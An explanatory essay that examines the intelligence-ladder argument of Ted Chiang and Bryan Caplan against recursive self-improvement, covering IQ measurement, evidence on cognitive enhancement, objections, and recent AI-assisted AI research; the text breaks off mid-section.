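# Can Humans Recursively Improve Their Own Intelligence? The Intelligence-Ladder Argument and the Evidence on Cognitive Enhancement

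## Intelligence, IQ scores and what counts as raising them

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. In humans, it would mean that people find a way to make minds more intelligent, those minds find a better way, and so on. Nobody has seen this happen, and people disagree about what to conclude from that. Intelligence may be no use for raising intelligence, or people may have already raised it modestly without those gains leading to further ones.

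Whether people can raise their own intelligence depends on what "intelligence" and "raise" mean. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) repeats a widely used definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thought and learning from experience. Lee and Morris (2025) separate three terms that people often use interchangeably. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor that different mental tests measure. IQ is a person's combined score on one particular set of tests. A person's IQ can change without a change in their g or their intelligence.

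### What an IQ score records

An IQ test consists of questions and puzzles of graded difficulty. Test-makers need no theory of the mind to grade them. *Binet's Error*, a paper on the inventor of the first intelligence test, explains that they rate a question or puzzle as harder when fewer people get it right.

The points a person earns mean little until an examiner compares them with those of other people of the same age. The current Wechsler test for children, one of the most widely used, has age bands four months wide. In the tables in *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019), a child who has just turned six needs 31 or 32 points on the vocabulary subtest to get a scaled score of 19, while a child about to turn twelve needs 46 or 47. Scaled scores have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so both children are three standard deviations above the average for their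 age. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The examiner adds up the scaled scores and uses another table to convert the total to a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. On that scale, a score of 115 puts a child ahead of about 84% of children of the same age, and 130 ahead of about 98%.

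An IQ score is a rank among people of the same age, not an amount of intelligence in the way that 40 kilograms is an amount of weight. A girl who reasons better every year from six to twelve may score 100 the whole time, because her classmates are improving too. Publishers also reset the average to 100 whenever they try out a test on a new sample, so the score cannot show a change in the whole population, such as the large rise in test performance over the twentieth century.

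### Where the scale runs out

An IQ score ranks a person against a sample of other people, and test publishers use surprisingly small samples. The sample for the children's test was 2,200. Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) lists 2,020 people for the adult test, which covers ages 16 to 90. Pearson collected that sample in 2023 and 2024. On a bell curve, the top scorer among 2,200 people would have an IQ of about 150. Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children reached 150 on any of the test's combined scores, and they would expect one child in 20 million to reach a full-scale IQ of 180.

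They nevertheless extended the tables to 210, after requests from the National Association for Gifted Children, whose psychologists wanted to tell very able children apart. The extension has some value for that purpose. In a sample of 108 highly gifted children, about 43% got a higher full-scale score under the new tables, and the highest score was 162. On the bell curve, a score of 210 corresponds to roughly one person in nine trillion. That is far more people than have ever lived, so scores at the top of the table are extrapolated from the curve and don't rank actual people.

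An IQ of 300, which the writer Ted Chiang uses to argue against an intelligence explosion, is 13.3 standard deviations above the average ((300 − 100) / 15). On the bell curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would score that high. If psychologists tested all eight billion people alive, the highest scorer would have an IQ near 195. No comparison group exists that could give a score of 300 a meaning, so we can't infer from it which problems such a person could solve, though it may serve as a picture of somebody extraordinarily clever.

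The physicist Stephen Hsu has calculated that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average intelligence. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander likens this to a food supplement that makes people so big and strong that they end up five light years tall. Whether or not such minds are possible, the IQ scale cannot describe them.

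The IQ scale has another problem, which affects the middle as well as the top. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, points out that IQ points are not units like inches or grams, which start from a true zero, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of how schools diagnose learning disabilities, treats the scores as ordinal at best, meaning that they rank people without measuring the distances between them. The 15 points from 70 to 85 may therefore represent quite a different amount of ability from the 15 points between 130 and 145.

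This matters for recursive improvement because the central question is whether the gains grow or shrink from one round to the next. If three rounds add 10, 8 and 6 IQ points, the gains shrink on the IQ scale, but they could grow on another scale that keeps everyone in the same order and stretches the upper end. Alexander runs into the same problem when comparing species by encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger than the gap between chimpanzee and human as a ratio (a factor of five against three) but smaller as a difference (two units against five). To say that improvement is accelerating, one needs some measure of what minds can do, beyond their IQ points.

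### What the scores predict

The rankings are still informative, and they are stable. Deary and colleagues report that people's scores at 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with their scores at about 80, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Scores are also strongly related to school performance. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* gives correlations with general intelligence of 0.61 to 0.77 for standardised school tests and about 0.44 for grades. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* followed 66,616 people born in Scotland in 1936 who had taken a test at about 11, and those with higher scores were less likely to have died by 79 (a hazard ratio of 0.80). This fits the usual finding, which Deary and colleagues put at a 20–25% lower risk of illness and death for each standard deviation of childhood IQ.

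Estimates of the correlation between general ability and job performance have fallen. The figure stood at 0.51 for years after 1998, but a 2022 reanalysis cut it to 0.31, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which uses only data from this century, puts it at 0.22. Squaring 0.22 shows that about 5% of the variance in performance is associated with differences in ability. The correlation is somewhat stronger in complex occupations, which include brain research, but the 5% figure is still a reason for caution about expecting a few extra IQ points to yield better inventors of intelligence-raising methods.

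### General intelligence

The reason for thinking that these tests measure something general is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. The psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 studies and found the pattern in every one, with a single general component, g, accounting for around 40% of the differences in performance. Below g in the hierarchy are broad skills such as memory, reasoning and speed, and below those are skills specific to each test. Deary and colleagues explain that a person may therefore do well on a vocabulary test through being generally intelligent, being good with words, being good at that sort of test, or having a good day.

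Two different sets of tests give nearly the same g, so it does not depend on the choice of puzzles. Its cause is still unknown. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that the same correlations could arise without a single underlying factor. Lee and Morris think genetic evidence now weighs against the idea that g is only a product of the statistics. If one common cause affects performance on all the tests, some genetic variants should shift performance on every test in the same direction, and one team found 27 places in the genome where they do. Lee and Morris admit that this evidence may not be definitive, because people who volunteer their DNA for research are not typical of the population.

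The hierarchy matters because a score can rise at any level of it. The clearest example is taking the test again. Researchers express such gains as an effect size, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so an effect size of 0.2 is 3 IQ points. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of methods for writing test questions by computer, people who sit an identical test twice gain 0.37 to 0.42 on average, or about 6 points. With a different version, they gain 0.22 to 0.23, or a little over 3 points. Some of the advantage remains years later. In the data described in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, scores seem to level off at the third sitting.

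People who score 6 points higher when they retake a test have not necessarily become more intelligent. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three possible explanations for such a gain: ability may have risen, something irrelevant such as nervousness may have faded, or people may have picked up tricks that work on that test. No one can tell from the score alone which of these happened. Someone who practises number series for a month will score higher on number series and will have a real new skill. A rise in general ability would also improve performance on other tasks, such as verbal reasoning and puzzles about shapes. Haier criticises several prominent reports of increased intelligence after short training courses for treating a higher score as higher ability.

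### Telling a real gain from an apparent one

Psychologists call improvement on unfamiliar kinds of task far transfer. For example, a woman who practises remembering strings of digits might then reason better with words. If she only gets better at remembering strings of letters, that is near transfer. Fadeout happens when a test-score gain shrinks after the programme that produced it ends, as when children leave a nursery programme 6 points ahead of their neighbours but are only 1 point ahead by the age of ten.

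Showing that a programme caused a gain also takes some care. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment by chance. For example, they might toss a coin for each of 200 children, give a food supplement to those who get heads, and test everyone. Both groups take the test equally often, so the benefit of practice cancels out, and the coin toss makes it unlikely that one group started with better-off parents.

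Such a trial is often too expensive or unethical to run. Researchers can instead use a natural experiment, such as a lottery for school vouchers, in which chance or an outside event has already sorted people into groups. Lee and Morris offer heredity as a better example. A parent carries two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one of them, with even odds, so genetic differences between siblings are as random as the split between treatment and control groups.

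### Four meanings of "raising intelligence"

Even a gain that passes every one of these checks can be any of four things.

An intervention may restore ability that some harm has taken away. A child whose diet lacks a nutrient the brain needs will do worse as a result, and a better diet may bring her back to where she would have been.

An enhancement may raise someone's IQ score within the normal range, say from 95 to 105. The change could be well worth having for that person, but a great many people already score 105, and adding one more does not make it possible to discover any new idea.

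A much larger gain would produce a mind more capable than any human mind in history. No ranking of people extends that far, so the evidence would have to come from what the mind achieved, such as theorems it proved or diseases it cured.

Finally, people may use a gain in intelligence to make the next gain, and only this is recursive. A country could end malnutrition, see its children's scores go up by 10 points, and have no better idea than before of how to add another 10. Even a mind beyond any human one would be a single gain if it could not work out how to make the next. A recursive process could begin with fairly ordinary researchers, as long as each gain made them better at finding the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this "cognitive reinvestment", by analogy with reinvesting the returns on money.

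The best-known argument that recursive improvement in intelligence would run away is about machines and comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

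Good was answering, among others, B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence was pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But if engineers could build one, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This assumes that more spending buys more intelligence, which may be true of machines but has no obvious equivalent in people. The argument also doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than its designer. If the improvements shrank fast enough, they could continue indefinitely without producing a machine much more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning can be applied to people improving human intelligence, where it becomes a claim we can compare with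 what people have managed so far.

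## The intelligence-ladder argument as Ted Chiang and Bryan Caplan make it

Ted Chiang and Bryan Caplan both doubted that machines would undergo an intelligence explosion, and both argued from the evidence that people have not recursively improved their own intelligence. Chiang, the science-fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, made the argument in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay published in The New Yorker in March 2021. Caplan, an economist, had made a similar case in a short blog post in 2013.

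Chiang begins with St Anselm, the medieval theologian who argued that God must exist because God is by definition the greatest being we can imagine, and a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't. Chiang thinks Good's argument has the same flaw, because Good derives the intelligence explosion from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, and defining such a machine is no reason to think anyone can build it. Chiang claims only that nobody has given a good reason to expect an explosion. He does not try to prove that one is impossible, and doubts that anyone could.

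### The ladder

Chiang imagines recursive self-improvement happening to people to see what it would involve. He uses IQ for convenience, because he takes believers in an intelligence explosion to assume that a single number can capture intelligence.

1. On the explosion view, a person with an IQ of 300 can work out how to turn someone with an IQ of 300 into someone with an IQ of 350. The person with an IQ of 350 can then solve the harder problem of getting from 350 to 400, and so on.
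2. If raising intelligence is a series of harder and harder problems, the ones at the bottom are the easiest, and fairly clever people should already be solving them.
3. Plenty of people have IQs of 130, and a smaller number have IQs of 160.
4. None of them has raised anyone from 70 to 100, or raised the intelligence of an animal.
5. So raising intelligence is not like solving a series of harder and harder puzzles, and we have no reason to expect the steps at the top.

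The first two steps of the argument yield a prediction, and according to the next two, it has failed. Many people could have fulfilled it. If IQ scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score above 130 and about one in 32,000 score above 160. In a world of eight billion, that would be around 180 million and 250,000 people, respectively.

Raising someone's IQ from 70 to 100 should also be easier than what an intelligence explosion requires, which is for each mind to produce another 50 points above itself. A helper with an IQ of 130 starts 60 points ahead of the person being helped and finishes 30 points ahead. If people fail even with that advantage, it is hard to see why a mind should succeed without it. The same argument applies to animals. Any adult is far more intelligent than a dog, and people have kept dogs for thousands of years, yet Chiang sees no sign that anyone has made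 an animal more intelligent.

Step 4 counts only a large gain as success, however. A rise from 70 to 100 is an effect size of 2, which takes someone from the bottom 2% or so to the middle of the population. If a better diet added 8 points to children's scores, step 4 would still be true, but the argument would be much weaker, because a ladder doesn't require steps 30 or 50 points apart. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, an undated reply to the essay, makes this point about the top of the scale. Somebody with an IQ of 300 might fail to produce a 350 but still manage a 301, and fifty such steps would cover the same distance. Chiang is a little more cautious than step 4 suggests, and says that we don't see strong evidence of success at the low end.

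### The threshold

Chiang considers one defense of the idea of an intelligence explosion, that there may be a threshold of intelligence below which nobody can raise anyone's intelligence at all. If the threshold is an IQ of 300, we should expect everyone with an IQ of 130 or 160 to fail, and we can't infer from their failure what would happen at higher levels.

He replies that crossing the threshold would not be enough. Perhaps the best that a person with an IQ of 300 can do is to raise other people to 200. That person could then give everyone around them an IQ of 200, which Chiang would consider an amazing achievement. But the people at 200 would be below the threshold and unable to raise anybody, and the person at 300 would have no way to produce a 301. The result would be a plateau. An explosion therefore needs two separate things to be true: some mind must be able to raise intelligence,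 and it must be able to raise it above its own level. (The mathematics of repeated improvement turns on the second.)

The threshold protects the explosion hypothesis from Chiang's evidence but also leaves it without evidence in its favour, since no one can check whether a person with an IQ of 300 could do what people with an IQ of 160 cannot. Walsh, a computer scientist, complains of a similar vagueness about machines in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Forecasters of a runaway often treat human intelligence as the tipping point without saying whether they mean the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. Walsh sees no reason for the tipping point to be at the human level, though he allows that there may be one somewhere. He also thinks it is circular to argue that humans are special because they can design new intelligence, since the dispute is about whether they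 can design one good enough to start a runaway.

### Understanding brains, or doing without

Chiang also suggests why even the lowest steps might be hard. He quotes a remark that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. He credits it to Emerson Pugh, a research engineer at IBM, but this seems to be a misattribution. O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced the remark to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who said that his father, Emerson M. Pugh, had used it around 1938. The father was a physicist, according to Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes*. The IBM engineer was Emerson W. Pugh, who was born in 1929 and would have been about nine in 1938.

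If the remark is true of every brain, it threatens the whole ladder, because a smarter brain would also be more complicated. Someone with an IQ of 300 would be no closer to understanding their own brain than someone with an IQ of 100. But the remark is a witticism about one brain trying to understand itself, while many thousands of people study the brain together, using microscopes and computers.

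Chiang's better evidence comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that biologists probably know as well as any animal. They have mapped the connections between its 302 neurons but still cannot fully explain what it does. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and Chiang suspects that we will need most of ours to understand the worm's 302, which does not bode well for understanding ourselves.

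Five years later, the worm is still a good example. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, count 6,393 chemical connections and 890 electrical ones in its nervous system. They describe the relationship between this wiring, the activity of the neurons and the worm's behaviour as unresolved. Researchers still lack direct recordings to confirm which of the chemical connections excite the next neuron and which inhibit it. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* reports that relatively little is known about how the neurons between the senses and the muscles jointly determine what the worm does next.

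Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm for nearly 40 years. In *Connectomes*, a review of research on such maps, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) consider them necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. A map shows where the connections are, but you can't tell from the number of connections between two neurons how strongly one affects the other. It also doesn't record the chemical state of the brain or how connections change with experience.

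The same review also gives some grounds for optimism. The fruit fly has about 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers have used its wiring to make correct predictions. In one case, they inferred from the connections alone that certain cells in the fly's visual system belonged to a circuit for detecting shapes, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Scientists can evidently understand parts of a brain long before they understand the whole, and understanding a part might be enough to improve the brain.

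Chiang anticipates the reply, from some believers in an intelligence explosion, that we could make a brain or a program more intelligent without fully understanding how it works. He says they imply that such systems have hidden "intelligence knobs", and that we need only be clever enough to find them. He isn't sure that we have many good candidates for these knobs.

He examines speed, a candidate people often suggest for machines. Suppose a program is as capable as an average human programmer, and we run it a hundred times faster for a year. That amounts to locking a programmer in a room for a century. At a thousand lines of code a day, a very high rate, the program would write about 36 million lines, not far short of the roughly 45 million in Windows XP. But making a more intelligent program would take a research breakthrough, which an average programmer might not achieve no matter how much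 time they had. Walsh makes the same point with a dog, which would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought.

The argument about speed assumes an average program, so it has little bearing on one as good as the best researchers. The reply quoted above also mentions adding computing power, which Chiang passes over. Engineers have made AI programs far more capable this way, without understanding the networks that result. But people have no equivalent, according to the same reply, since nobody can attach a second brain to their own. For humans, the possible methods include nutrients, drugs and genetic changes, and only experiments can show whether any of them works.

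### A compiler that improves itself once

Chiang's other supporting example is the compiler, a real kind of program that improves itself. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. Suppose a programmer has a compiler, CompilerZero, that runs slowly and produces slow programs. She writes the source code for a better one and uses CompilerZero to translate it. The result, CompilerOne, produces fast programs but runs slowly, because CompilerZero made it. She then uses CompilerOne to translate its own source code and gets CompilerTwo, which produces fast programs and also runs fast.

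The compiler has improved itself, but it cannot do so again. If the programmer feeds the same source code to CompilerTwo, she gets another copy of CompilerTwo. Programmers rely on this. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, part of the instructions for building a widely used compiler, describes compiling the program three times, the second and third time with the version just made. In theory the last two versions should produce the same results, and programmers can run a command to check that they do.

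The compiler example shows that one round of self-improvement doesn't guarantee another. It is weaker as a forecast, because the compiler stops for a known reason. It translates a design and cannot think of a better one, so the source code is the same in every round. As Chiang says, compilers have improved enormously since the 1960s because human programmers kept rewriting them. The example leaves open whether a program that could do the rewriting would also stop. People who expected self-improving AI drew this distinction early. The mailing-list message *Re: Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* separates a "self-optimizing compiler" from a "seed AI" that could go on improving. According to the message, a program with a limited set of methods makes the improvements those methods allow, and may then improve faster, but not in new ways.

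The same question arises for people. A student who learns a good way to study can use it to learn about studying, and may get a little better at it. She will then need a new idea, and applying the old one faster may not give her one.

### Caplan's version

In a 2013 Econlib post, Caplan responds to the publication of a free e-book of a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He grants that we can imagine someone clever enough to make himself cleverer, and then cleverer again, until the rest of us cannot understand him, but he gives two reasons to "yawn" at the idea.

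The first is that we don't see it happening. High-IQ adults, like low-IQ adults, typically get no smarter as they age. Caplan adds that this seems true even of those who spend their careers studying intelligence, and asks, "If they can't do it, who can?" These people have the ability, the knowledge and an obvious motive, so if anyone had started to climb the ladder, we would expect it to be them.

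Caplan gives no data for this, and IQ scores are not well suited to testing it because they rank people within an age group. He is probably right that intelligence researchers do not overtake their contemporaries over their careers, but their research could succeed without that. A fifty-year-old psychologist who discovered how to make infants more intelligent would have done what Caplan says nobody can, without changing her own IQ. Chiang's version is the better test because it concerns whether clever people can raise anyone's intelligence, not just their own.

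Caplan's second reason is that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually "asymptote", or level off. Even if clever creatures could keep raising their own intelligence, he would expect each increase to be smaller than the last.

Economists find this natural. In *Value Explosions Are Rare*, his reply to the post, Hanson largely agrees. A company may hope that one more feature will bring in customers, whose money will pay for another feature, and so on to enormous profits. This does happen, but rarely, and the growth soon slows. Hanson allows two large exceptions. One is destruction, which often feeds on itself, as when a small fire burns down a house. The other is the world as a whole, where many small improvements seem to make further improvements easier. Chiang similarly thinks that recursive self-improvement happens at the level of human civilisation but not of individuals,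 as the commentary *Until Its Time Comes* points out.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives more evidence that growth levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad reports that the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Research slows down too, because people make the easy discoveries first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so cleverer researchers would face it too.

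This is good evidence that runaway growth ends, but not of where it ends. One of Caplan's readers pointed out in a comment that levelling off at an IQ of 110 would be very different from levelling off far above any human mind. Growth could also fall between the two options Caplan's wording suggests, ever smaller increases and a leap to infinity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent models imply, but also that growth can be faster than exponential without doing this.

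Caplan ends by saying what he falls back on when arguments run out: "I'll believe it when I see it."

### Which premises the evidence can settle

Some of these premises are empirical claims: that nobody has raised a person's IQ from 70 to 100, that nobody has made an animal more intelligent, and that clever adults do not get cleverer. A single well-documented counterexample would refute any one of them.

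Other arguments are inductive, based on what has happened so far. One is that nobody has raised intelligence, so we should expect that nobody will. Another, Caplan's second reason, is that other self-reinforcing processes have levelled off, so this one will too. One success would not refute the claim about levelling off. If a nutrient added 10 points to children's scores and a second dose added nothing, that claim would look stronger. But an induction is only as good as the resemblance between the old cases and the new one. Most of the clever people who have ever lived knew nothing about DNA, so their failure to raise intelligence is weak evidence about what people who can read and edit DNA will do.

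The conceptual premise, in step 2 of Chiang's argument, is that raising intelligence mainly requires intelligence and is easier the lower one starts. Chiang takes this premise from his opponents to show that it leads to a false prediction. Walsh attacks it directly, arguing that being intelligent enough to do a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. People learn particular skills far more easily than they learn to learn better in general, and he says raising one's IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a century ago. He regards this objection as one of the strongest against runaway growth in intelligence.

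Thorstad finds the same confusion in an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who cites the large difference between what the computing pioneer Alan Turing designed and what an average person could have designed. Thorstad answers that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and much less capable of designing intelligent systems. Another requirement may be the ability to tell which problems are worth working on, which *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research on machines, discusses as a separate bottleneck.

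If intelligence and the ability to raise it are different things, Good cannot infer the second from the first. He can only build it into his definition of intelligence, which is what Chiang objects to. But the distinction also weakens the ladder argument, because the 250,000 people with IQs above 160 may have failed for lack of the right tools or the right idea. In that case, their failure is little evidence of how far intelligence would take someone who had what they lacked.

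The other half of the premise, that the lower steps are easier, is also open to doubt. IQ points are not equal units, so the scale can't show how the difficulty of getting from 70 to 100 compares with that of getting from 300 to 350. Comparisons across species are harder still. In an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, also in March 2021, Chiang predicted that software would climb from the level of an amoeba to those of an ant, a mouse, a dog and a chimpanzee, rather than jump straight past humans. *Ted Chiang's interesting thoughts about AI* (2021), a blog post about the interview, questions whether such a ranking means much, since computers could already do sums and play chess.

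## The case that the argument fails

The ladder argument rests on people's failure to raise their own intelligence. Some critics deny that people have failed, while others agree that they have but attribute this to something other than the difficulty of the problem.

Daublin, a reader of Caplan's post on Econlib, replied that people do improve their intelligence, for example by learning how to study. Another reader, jsalvatier, called Caplan's points "uncharacteristically silly" because clever people have no powerful way to change how their brains work. These replies are in tension, since people who can't alter their brains are unlikely to be making themselves much cleverer. Both could be partly right if people have had some success with the few things they could easily change.

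### Some low scores have already gone up

The most direct objection is that step 4 of Chiang's argument is false. Carl, another of Caplan's readers, pointed out that clever people are more likely to protect their children from lead poisoning and iodine deficiency, and to look for intelligence in a partner or an egg donor. If measures like these have raised low scores enough, people have already used their intelligence to raise other people's, at the low end where Chiang says we should look. The argument would then lose its factual premise and the induction based on it.

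A sceptic can answer that removing lead only repairs damage, and that once every child has enough iodine, more of it does nothing. On this view, people have only helped others reach the intelligence they would have had without lead exposure or iodine deficiency, which doesn't count as climbing the ladder.

That is a good reason not to expect an explosion from better nutrition, but it changes the argument. Chiang's example was a rise from 70 to 100, and he didn't require the low score to have any particular cause. If repairs don't count, climbing the lower rungs is no longer an easy problem that clever people should have solved by now. Raising a healthy child above her natural level may be hard wherever she starts.

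### Brains are hard to change

The second objection is that people have failed because they lacked access, not intelligence. Suppose a biologist suspects that changing one gene would help people to reason. She can't usefully try it on herself, because her brain has already developed with the old version. If the law allowed, she could try it on an embryo, but she would have to wait about eleven years for the child to take an informative IQ test and, if the change worked, about thirty to gain a cleverer colleague. At thirty years a round, there has been time for only four rounds since Alfred Binet published the first intelligence test in 1905, and for most of that period nobody could edit a gene.

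This removes step 2, the premise that fairly clever people should already be solving the easy problems. That premise holds only if a lack of cleverness is holding them back. If experiments on people are slow and restricted, we should expect very little progress even on easy problems.

The sceptic's best answer is the record with animals, which is a fairer test of this objection than the record with people. Scientists have been able to alter the genes of mice for more than thirty years, a new generation takes about three months, and the rules are much looser than for people. If access were the only obstacle, scientists should have produced remarkably clever mice by now. Access may also be of little use without understanding. Biologists can look up every connection in the roundworm's nervous system, but they can't tell from this which ones to change to make a cleverer worm.

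The access objection also doesn't make an intelligence explosion among humans more likely, because even a genius would have to wait for the child to grow up. Suppose an experiment takes two years of thought and eleven years of waiting. A researcher who thought a thousand times faster would shorten each experiment from thirteen years to just over eleven.

Yudkowsky considers a similar speed-up for research on machines in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. Chollet, an AI researcher, had written an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might make progress fifty times faster rather than a thousand, because they would have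 to wait for their computers. Whatever the exact figure, waiting for a computer clearly takes less time than waiting for a child to grow up.

### Programs are easier to change

Chiang was ultimately arguing about machines, and programs allow experiments that brains don't. A programmer can change any part of a program, make a thousand copies with a different change in each, test them all overnight and keep the best. The AI company Anthropic describes a small example in *When AI builds itself*. It gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Nobody can run an experiment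 like this on a human brain, so people's failure to improve brains is weak evidence about programs.

By late 2026, AI was doing a good deal of the work of improving AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, measures how much autonomous AI programs, or agents, contribute to the company's research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, though researchers had also changed what they delegated. The people interviewed credited humans with the ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found that models were improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate on well-defined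 tasks, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This is recursive improvement with people still involved, and it goes well beyond Chiang's compiler, which could only translate a design. It isn't yet an explosion because, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues, automating tasks is different from speeding up progress, and both are different from runaway improvement. OpenAI had said in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and that computing power also limits progress.

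### Research is the work of many people

Chiang asks what a person with an IQ of 130 or 160 has managed to do to raise someone else's intelligence. But nobody with an IQ of 160 could build a passenger jet alone either. Jets come from an industry with wind tunnels, textbooks and a century of earlier aeroplanes. If raising intelligence is a similar sort of problem, progress depends less on the world having 250,000 people with IQs above 160 than on how long a large field of research has had suitable instruments. For most of its history, intelligence research could do little more than give people tests and compare the results.

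Chollet emphasises that thinking depends heavily on things outside the brain. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he says, would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. With books, mathematics and the internet, the same brain would achieve far more today. Romeo Stevens, one of Caplan's readers, went further and counted pencil and paper as intelligence enhancement. By that definition, humans have been recursively improving their own intelligence for thousands of years.

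If this objection is right, step 4 does not follow from step 3, because the number of clever individuals is not enough to work out when the problem should have been solved. But the objection is also a problem for people who expect an intelligence explosion. Chollet uses the same point to reach a conclusion much like Chiang's. He argues that if it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, then one such AI should not be able to build a better one, "no more than any of us can".

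Yudkowsky replies that people work together rather badly. The world chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters, even though his brain was only somewhat better than theirs. Yudkowsky partly blames how slowly people exchange ideas through speech, and expects a single large mind to do better. But if one exceptional mind is worth thousands of ordinary ones, Chiang can fairly ask what exceptional people have achieved, so the critics can't easily use both points.

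I find it hard to imagine Kasparov doing as well against the world at brain research, where a team needs surgeons, statisticians, microscopes and patients, and so

 the game is weak evidence about research of that kind. The sceptic has a better answer in Thorstad's figures for drug development, where a large and well-equipped field has found less and less for its money.

### Evolution managed without understanding anything

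Natural selection produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how brains work. Random genetic changes made some of our ancestors' brains slightly different, and the changes that helped them raise more children spread. This is a reason to doubt Chiang's suggestion that raising intelligence may be hard because we don't understand brains. People can use the same method. Farmers bred better cattle long before anyone knew about DNA, and choosing between embryos by their predicted test scores would not require a theory of the brain either.

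This answers Pugh's remark that a brain simple enough to understand would be too simple to understand itself. It doesn't refute any of the ladder's five steps, because Chiang offers the remark only as a possible reason people have failed. If understanding isn't necessary, the failure is more puzzling, and a critic needs one of the other objections to explain it.

Time is part of the explanation, because hominid brains grew over a few million years, and three million years is about 120,000 generations of 25 years each. Selection also works by letting less successful variants die out or leave fewer children, and nobody could defend a research programme that did the same. Yudkowsky thinks a designer could be much quicker. Natural selection never made an animal with steel bones or wheels, because no series of small, useful changes leads there. Engineers use steel and wheels all the time, because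 they can go straight to a design without making each intermediate step useful.

He may be right, but evolution is no evidence for it. Evolution raised intelligence without having any, which proves that intelligence can be raised but leaves open whether being more intelligent helps to raise it. Good's intelligence explosion requires that it help a lot.

Evolution may also provide evidence about how hard the next step would be. Yudkowsky argues from the growth of hominid brains that each increase in size brought a larger benefit than the one before, probably because the way the brain worked was improving too. Another of Caplan's readers, NZ, concluded nearly the opposite, that average human intelligence already suits our environment and a longer working memory would be as much of a hindrance as a shorter one. That conclusion is hasty, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants,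 and a brain could be better at mathematics without helping its owner have more children.

### Every child may already do it

The blogger bhauth argues in *AI self-improvement is possible* (2023) that people do improve their own intelligence, and that we overlook it because it happens in childhood. The argument is meant to explain why humans take longer to grow up than any other animal. A long childhood is a serious disadvantage, so it must bring some benefit. Horses are larger than humans but reach full size sooner, which suggests that humans need the extra time to develop their brains rather than their bodies.

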